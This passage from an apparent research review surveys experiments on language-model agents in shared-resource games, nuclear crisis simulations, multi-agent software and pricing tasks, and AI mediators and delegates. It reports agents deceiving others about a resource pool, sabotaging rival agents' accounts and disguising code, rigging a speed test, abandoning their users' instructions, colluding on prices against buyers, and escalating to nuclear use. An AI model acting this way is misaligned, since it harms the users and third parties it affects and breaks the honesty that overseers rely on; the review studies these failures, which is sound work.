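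Borah's own game, SovSim, keeps GovSim's 12 rounds and regrowing resource. Four agents share a pool of $120. In each round, every agent takes between $0 and $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. A full pool therefore lasts as long as the agents together take no more than $60 a round, or $15 each. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasts all 12 rounds.

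An agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If an agent takes another $3, it earns 1 point but all four agents lose 0.75 each, so the taker gains 0.25 overall and the other three lose a total of 2.25. If everyone takes $15, each agent earns 20 points and the pool recovers. If everyone takes $30, each earns 10 points and the pool is empty.

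With equal agents, five of the six models that Borah reports in most detail preserved the pool in every run. This is much better than the GovSim results, but the games differed as well as the models.

### A boss or a king

Borah then gave one of the four agents more power, following a laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. A boss has the same limit on what it can take as the other agents but acts last, after seeing what they took. A king also acts last and may take everything that remains. In another version, the king announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The other agents see only the announcement. The table gives survival rates over five runs.

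| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie.

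Self-interest alone doesn't explain these collapses. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 points, while a king who takes $15 earns 20 points and can do the same next round. So emptying the pool earns a king more only in the last round. Kings running on GPT-4o and o3 behaved roughly this way in the runs that survived, taking little at first and a large share at the end. With GPT-4o mini, the pool lasted one round on average and all four agents together earned 42 points, while a patient king could have earned about 240 alone.

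The models also did better on questions about the game than in the game itself. When Borah asked GPT-4o mini 50 separate questions about how much an agent could sustainably take, it answered all of them correctly. In a similar test, o4-mini identified every false announcement about the pool, yet its societies collapsed in every run with a king who could lie.

Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Across the eleven models, the larger the share this agent took, the earlier the pool tended to collapse (r = −0.86). Part of that correlation is built into the game, since a pool collapses when somebody takes too much. The average share can also hide a few large withdrawals, which the $30 limit prevents a boss from making. GPT-5 took on average about 37 per cent of what the others had left in both roles, but its pool survived every run when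 it was boss and none when it was king.

The weaker agents could not talk, punish anyone or form a coalition, so the experiment shows what unequal power does without the checks that real irrigation systems and fisheries often have. Borah also finds that GPT-4o came closest to the people in the earlier experiment, while smaller models took three to four times as much. However, each of those 280 people played only once, so a human king had no future rounds to protect.

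Other commons research has added some of the missing institutions. In SanctSim, by Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute. According to Borah's summary, models trained for step-by-step reasoning more often refused to pay for punishment and let others contribute, which lowered everyone's payoff. Punishment protects cooperation only if someone is willing to pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues instead had agents explicitly consider future consequences, and the shared resources lasted longer.

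### Larger groups reach different conventions

All of Borah's societies had four members, and results from small groups may not hold for large ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the population size in a two-word version of the matching game that Barrie and Törnberg criticised. Agents in this game have no conflict of interest, because each pair gains or loses points together. The researchers measured how likely four models were to pick each word after every possible recent history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than they could have run directly.

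In small populations, chance often decided which word won. As the population grew, the same word won more often, until it won every time. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. The population size needed for a certain result ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Populations sometimes converged on a different word from the one a single agent preferred. A lone Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". The result also depended on the model. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

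Suppose the town's northerners and southerners have different names for the disputed road, and their delegates need a common one. A trial with a few delegates might end with either name, while a full launch with thousands might always end with the northern one, even though nobody chose that result. The comparison is limited because, unlike the simulated agents, real delegates would have instructions to prefer their own group's name and might not all run on one model.

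### Nuclear crises between language models

Crisis simulations add an opponent that gains when the agent loses. Rivera and colleagues ran an early series in 2024. In each game, one model played every country and chose among actions ranging from sending messages and building trade links to invasion and nuclear attack, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long out of date. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons.

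In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Every turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the rival's choices for that turn. The action could differ from the announced intention.

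The escalation scale had 30 options, which the models saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Scores of 125 or more meant at least nuclear signalling, such as an alert. A score of 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons, and 850 meant threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of a game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

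| Model | Signalling (125) | Tactical use (450) | Strategic threat (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The rival backed down after a nuclear threat or attack in only a quarter of the 268 cases that Payne could follow up. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

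In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In several of the deadline games, opponents had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and failed to predict its late escalation. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, including threats to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

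### How much the crisis games show

The rules account for some of the escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the side with more territory won regardless of the damage it had suffered. In Fearon's model, a deal can suit both sides because fighting harms them both. Payne's players could gain territory only by taking it from each other, so they had little reason to make concessions.

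The game also included accidents. Once an action reached the nuclear part of the scale, it had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, never milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, notes that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne reports this too, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. The post objects that the headline figures mix accidents with choices, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent does not measure its willingness to start such a war. It adds that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear strikes on military targets, or anything worse, in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. The figure of 95 per cent of games can therefore make the models seem more aggressive than they usually were.

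Another objection is that the models' behavior may reflect what they have read. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on such texts would be likely to escalate in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, the same model might behave differently in a dispute about a road or an insurance claim, because it would draw on different texts.

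They also argue that these games are not evidence about human leaders, because the players are language models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes the games as more useful, but for mapping possible routes to escalation, not for predicting outcomes. The results can still be relevant to AI advisers. In Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that such systems already help to shape human strategists' discussions.

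States in a war game differ from most social groups. Each state has a single leader and an army, has no court or police force above it, and can destroy its rival. Most social groups live under a common law, have members who also belong to other groups, and must go on sharing a town or a country after the dispute. Payne added further pressure in the instructions by describing one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Because the study included only 21 games, it is better evidence that these models can escalate under such conditions than of how often they would.

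### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can escalate conflict even when their task doesn't mention war. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with up to four hours per run.

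The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents reached these truces by explaining their instructions to each other, removing their sabotage and often asking for a human to decide. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then restored the others' access.

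This resembles the misread moves that can set off retaliation between groups playing tit-for-tat. None of the agents was hostile at the start, but each one's normal work destroyed the others' work. Explaining the conflict cleared up the misunderstanding, but the instructions were still incompatible, so somebody had to give way. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and adopt the fastest. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. By the standard Liu applied to delegates, conceding without the owner's approval would count as a breach, even though it ended the conflict.

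Anthropic also found agents cooperating too readily. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Buyers had no agent in the game and would have paid the higher prices. A social group without a delegate might lose out in the same way.

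Agents running on one model tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can turn a small mistake into a general failure. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all switched to betrayal together even though they could talk. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system had no way to coordinate and sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic doesn't report how often these patterns occurred. It expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

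Groups can also reach agreement without using information that only one member has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while the facts each agent held alone pointed to the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Delegates who reach a consensus quickly may therefore ignore the one delegate who knows how a proposal would harm its group.

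### Conditions for lasting cooperation

The table compares the main designs by the features that bargaining theory treats as important.

| Setting | Equal power | Messages between agents | Ways to retaliate | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borah: commons with equal agents | Yes | None | Only by taking more | The pool lasted |
| Borah: commons with a king | No | None, or the king's announcements | Only by taking more | The pool collapsed |
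| Payne: nuclear crises | Different strengths | Announced intentions | Escalation | Nuclear use |
| Anthropic: rewriting software | Yes, at first | Possible | Lockouts and sabotage | Truce or force, depending on the model |
| Anthropic: pricing | Yes | With and without | Price cuts | Collusion |
| Anthropic: shared job system | Yes | None | None | Overload |

The evidence is strongest for equal power, because Borah changed the distribution of power while keeping the resource and the models the same. The kind of inequality also seems to matter. When Anthropic asked up to 80 agents to build a computer game together, it made little difference to their coordination to appoint one of them chief executive, who could assign work but had no right to take everyone else's share.

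Messages helped when they let agents explain a conflict before it escalated. In Payne's games, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so neither could propose a truce for the current turn. The announcements were also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4's actions mostly matched its announcements at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its actions in the middle of the scale were more aggressive than announced. In the pricing game, communication benefited the agents but harmed everyone else.

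The ability to retaliate did not reliably restrain agents. In the crises and the software dispute, it more often gave them a means of escalating, although in the theory of repeated play the prospect of retaliation can keep the peace. No study in the table tests the kind of mild, shared penalty that human communities often use to protect a commons, such as a fine that the whole group has agreed on.

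Repeated contact was not enough to keep agents cooperating either. Borah's agents knew they had 12 rounds together, and the less capable kings still emptied the pool at once. The more patient kings waited until the last round, when, in theory, the threat of future losses disappears. A deadline can also remove that threat in a crisis, since a side about to lose for good has no later turns to protect. A negotiation between delegates might be safer without a known final round, or with a rule that leaves the current arrangement in place if time runs out.

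None of these features had the same effect on every model. In Payne's Alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash reached a strategic threat within 16 turns. Newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Mythos 5 peacefully ended disputes that Opus 4.6 fought out, but GPT-5 destroyed a commons that the older GPT-4o had preserved. GPT-5 succeeded in all ten runs with equal agents or with a boss but failed five times with a king, so a developer who tested only the first two arrangements would have had no warning of the failures.

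## Experiments with AI mediators between people who disagree

Researchers have tried several kinds of AI help on people with opposing political views, because simulated agents cannot show whether people would accept an AI mediator's proposals or think differently about their opponents afterwards. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes a statement for the whole group to share. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

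### How the Habermas Machine works

The system works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room. Participants never talk to each other. They usually form groups of five, and a round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
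3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program treats these predictions as votes and uses them to select the statements it shows the group.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the group ranks those too.
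7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The system uses the Schulze voting rule, which Chooi and colleagues criticise for letting a slight majority override everyone else. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a fairly small and dated language model that the researchers trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than any other part of the system. The specially trained predictor outperformed a much larger general-purpose model.

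The same paper warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If the town's southerners were such a group, the simulated election could discard the drafts they would have liked. They could still vote in step 5, but only on the remaining statements.

### Results of the UK trials

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the AI mediator with human ones, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time.

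This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements also averaged 126 words against the amateurs' 105, although participants still agreed with the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

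The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the statements. Groups ranked the statements produced with critiques higher than those produced without them.

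Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one person switching sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

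Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself, as division stayed the same when 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of a group statement. But an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. The quality of a joint statement may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine writes it.

The researchers also used a text-analysis model to place each statement on a scale from 0, the majority's average position, to 1, the minority's. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. The first statements were at 0.29 on this scale, and revising them in response to critiques moved them to 0.36.

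People's own views tended to move the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority can therefore win concessions in the text while losing supporters in the group. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, which is evidence against slanted statements having caused the shift. The minority may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or some of its members may have given way.

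Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 formed a representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. The assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the researchers had screened the project's questions to avoid provoking offensive comments.

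### From five people to a thousand

In 2026, the developers put more weight on reaching more people than on outperforming human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* starts from a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, give them equal influence and let them think carefully, but achieving one of these aims tends to make another harder to achieve. A referendum includes everyone but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates but leaves most people out. A language model can read a thousand written opinions in one go, which is more than any human mediator could combine.

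However, the trials tested groups of no more than five people. The paper acknowledges that a statement written to please a thousand people may have very little content, and that it would be hard to check whether the model had invented some of the opinions. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the result at each level.

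This makes the process easier to check, but the seating plan could decide the outcome. If two camps support rival statements and a majority prevails at every level, a camp can win with only 216 of the 1,000 residents, by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating would make such a victory very unlikely. It would also leave a 40 per cent minority outnumbered at most tables, so a majority rule could remove the minority's position at the first level. According to the paper, designers can choose a rule that gives minorities more weight.

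Participants would still have to read, write and return for each round. According to *Habermolt*, the attention this requires is the remaining limit on the scale of deliberation. AI representatives that deliberate in people's place are meant to remove that limit.

### Reflection before a discussion

An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion and then take no part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

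Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the messages in each group's text chat on seven criteria, including the quality of the reasons and respect for counterarguments.

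The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot against writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Writing alone against video | No detectable difference | 0.08, not significant |

A d of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. The chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members already agreed, but there were only 88 such groups.

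One weakness is that Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of another model and with human judgements, and found good agreement. This makes the problem less likely, though the human check covered only 108 messages.

The effects on attitudes were weaker. Just after the reflection, chatbot users reported more empathy for their opponents than people who had written alone (d = 0.15), and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people in either of the other conditions. By the end of the discussion, participants in all three conditions scored similarly on most questions. Writing alone had made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video had.

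The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions more than how much they changed them. During the reflection stage, 30 per cent of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. Over the whole experiment, the average change was almost the same in all three conditions, which is some reassurance that the chatbot did not steer people towards a particular view.

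Everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, so the experiment does not show whether one well-prepared participant would improve the discussion for the rest. In a real town, some residents would use the chatbot and others would arrive unprepared.

### Suggested messages and the choice of company

Other systems help while people are talking. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages. The person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak and argue for their views. Their policy positions did not change.

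In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied what happens when people can leave a conversation they dislike, as they can outside an experiment. The 711 participants joined 80 online sessions, each with 6 to 15 people split into small groups. They discussed a controversial topic for four three-minute rounds. After each round, anyone could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

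In the main experiment, some sessions had no AI help. In others, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. Individual assistance used only the participant's own opinion, and the model was instructed to reinforce that opinion firmly even if it was divisive. Relational assistance also used the other group members' opinions. It stayed consistent with the participant's view but acknowledged other people's points and looked for common ground.

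The researchers measured segregation by how closely people's opinions matched those of others in their group. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when like-minded people group together.

| Compared with no assistance | Individual assistance | Relational assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Change in segregation per round | −0.010, not significant | −0.056 |
| Change in opinion distance between groups per round | +0.184 | −0.060, not significant |
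| Share of messages written by AI | 45% | 37% |
| Participants who used no suggestions | 18% | 26% |

Only relational assistance reduced segregation. Individual assistance left the main measure almost unchanged, but the groups' average opinions moved further apart. An assistant can therefore help each user make their case while the groups' opinions diverge. The instruction to be firm may have made this effect stronger than with an ordinary writing assistant, although Huq and colleagues consider the design similar to common forms of personalisation.

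Only 6 per cent of participants ever revised their opinion. People switched groups about as often with AI help as without it, but the help changed which groups they chose. Without assistance, people wrote less positive messages when the rest of their group held more distant views. Relational assistance largely removed this pattern. Groups that exchanged many positive messages also tended to become more diverse in the next round, but the researchers did not vary tone independently, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

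In further sessions, participants saw no suggested messages, only a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. Their tone improved slightly, but segregation was about the same as without assistance. These sessions took place in May 2026, many months after the main experiment, so other differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the comparison.

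When participants used a suggestion, they sent it unedited 96 per cent of the time. Some of the friendliness in their opponents' messages therefore came from GPT-4o, and people may trust a friendly message less if they suspect that an AI system wrote it. However, the messages that participants with relational assistance wrote themselves also became more positive. Huq and colleagues add that less segregation is not always better, because leaving a group can protect someone from harassment.

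### Whether a mediator should aim for agreement

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. People need some shared understanding to argue at all, but that does not mean an argument should end in agreement. Other critics warn that a system built to maximise agreement can hide conflicts of values and replace political action with well-optimised text. In the town, a statement that both groups value the road could win wide support while leaving out who should control it.

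The developers reply that common ground does not have to mean consensus. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records their discussion, including what remains in dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A statement could set out where the group agrees and disagrees, in preparation for a vote or a negotiation.

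This is a good answer to the claim that mediation must suppress disagreement, but it fits the experiments less well. The developers trained the system to maximise endorsement, which they measured by asking whether participants personally agreed with the statement. Personal agreement is a stronger test than accepting a statement for the sake of discussion. In two-thirds of rounds, participants also said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned something from the process, or adopted a well-written compromise too readily.

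Zaghouani proposes that every statement list the conflicts it leaves unresolved and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. These rules would make it harder to pass off a bland statement as agreement. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues more generally that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The reflection chatbot comes closer to this, because people still hold the discussion themselves. But the objection also applies to part of that experiment, because its quality score gave groups credit for trying to build consensus.

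### People who do not want an AI mediator

A mediator can only represent people who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. Those already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant. Respondents answered questions about AI's role without seeing real AI output, so some might have reacted differently after trying a system. Participants in the UK trials knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and still endorsed them, but people who object to AI may never have signed up.

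This matters most when scepticism is more common in one group than in another. If half of the town's 40 southerners refuse to use the mediator and all 60 northerners accept it, the southerners' share of participants falls from 40 to 25 per cent. A system that gives participants equal weight would then underrepresent southerners, even if it treated every participant fairly. Some members of the Snohomish County panel wanted their county to use no AI at all, and an AI mediator would have been unlikely to settle that question to their satisfaction.

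The developers suggest explaining how the system works and letting participants correct its predictions about them. A human facilitator could also edit the AI's drafts before showing them to the group. These measures might win over people who distrust the output, but probably not those who object in principle to a machine writing political statements.

### From disagreement to conflict between groups

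People can disagree about an issue without belonging to hostile groups. In the UK trials, someone might be in the minority on prisons and in the majority on childcare. Participants didn't have to defend a community's interests, and no money or territory depended on the statement. Conflict between groups adds competing interests, loyalty to one's own side and often a history of harm.

These differences affect whether mediation can work. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their opinions honestly. If its statement decided who controlled the road, each group might exaggerate its position to pull the compromise its way, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that participants could learn to manipulate the system through repeated use. The machine also cannot make either side keep a promise, and in Fearon's account the lack of such enforcement is a central reason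 why groups fight. Its participants do not meet, and the paper acknowledges that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which written exchanges through a mediator do little to build.

Disputes between buyers and sellers somewhat resemble conflicts between competing social groups, because each side wants a different outcome for itself. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also increased the parties' combined gains was only marginally significant. Calmer disputants may find a deal more easily, but this experiment does not firmly establish that.

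*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It ran from April to July 2024, during the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023. The participants included Jewish Israelis, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. The project combined language models with online dialogues and bridging, which ranks statements by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported.

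Reporting agreement for each side separately is a stricter test than reporting an overall average, which could hide one side's opposition. The result shows that people can use such a process during a war. But the peacebuilders had already committed to working with the other side. As a case study, the project also cannot show how much of the agreement was due to AI. It is weak evidence of what would be acceptable to most Israelis or Palestinians, or to the armed groups and governments that would have to carry out an agreement.

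The experiments provide little evidence of how long any effect lasts. The UK trials measured opinions immediately after each session. In the reflection experiment, most differences in attitude had faded by the end of a session that took about half an hour. The participants who switched groups talked for only 12 minutes in total. Huq and colleagues cite evidence that attempts to reduce polarisation by changing individuals often have short-lived effects. Li and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but those conversations concerned one person's beliefs, whereas trust between two groups also depends on what each group does after the mediation ends.

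## Experiments with AI delegates that act for people

An AI delegate can handle a whole exchange for a person, whereas an AI mediator needs people to state their views and respond to its drafts. The result therefore depends on how well the delegate bargains and how well it knows what that person wants. The AI developer Anthropic has tested both with its own staff.

### Four markets with the same people and goods

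Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for personal belongings that 69 employees in San Francisco joined in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack for a week without consulting the employees they represented.

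Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. The employees learned which it was after a survey about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

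The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
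| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so each price effect was 12 or 13 per cent of a typical sale. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates could be too high because the agents chose their own trading partners, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, even though Anthropic assigned models to people at random.

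The estimates imply that if both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents, so most of Opus's price advantage comes at the other party's expense. The extra deals might have created value, since both sides can gain from a sale, but Opus agents might also have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

### A disadvantage that owners did not report

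Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 survey respondents who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

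Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. The ratings fit this conclusion but do not establish it. With 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, and an average near 4 can result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Some employees may also have noticed a difference of two or three dollars and not cared. On the other hand, the survey showed them their results in all four markets, while a real customer would see only one result and have even less reason to suspect a problem.

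### Instructions and the people who give them

Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem generous to their colleagues. Agents with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they did not pay less as buyers. Their sales brought in about $6 more, but their owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect. The owners influenced the price much more through the asking prices they named than through the bargaining style they requested.

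Anthropic acknowledges some tension between Project Deal and an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies did affect their agents' results. Liang and Xu (2026) explain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Imas and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote the prompts. Differences between those people carried over into the results and grew. In Project Deal, by contrast, Claude interviewed everyone in a similar way and Anthropic used the answers to set up the agents, which may have evened out differences in prompting skill. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, which it had not assigned at random.

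### Agents that trade well for the wrong book

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a five-minute chat about their reading, each participant sent a Claude agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents had inferred their tastes.

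The agents put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the same order as their owners, or 61 per cent, compared with about half for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is much closer to guessing than to full agreement. The agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mainly because they did not know enough about their owners, so better negotiation would have solved only a small part of the problem.

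Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

In both projects, a developer tested its own models on its own staff, who knew AI well and had to go on working with the people they traded with. Neither project shows how delegates would behave between strangers, or between groups that distrust each other. The goods, such as books, were also worth little, so a disappointing trade was easier to accept than an unfair rent would be.

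### Stronger models and more patient ones

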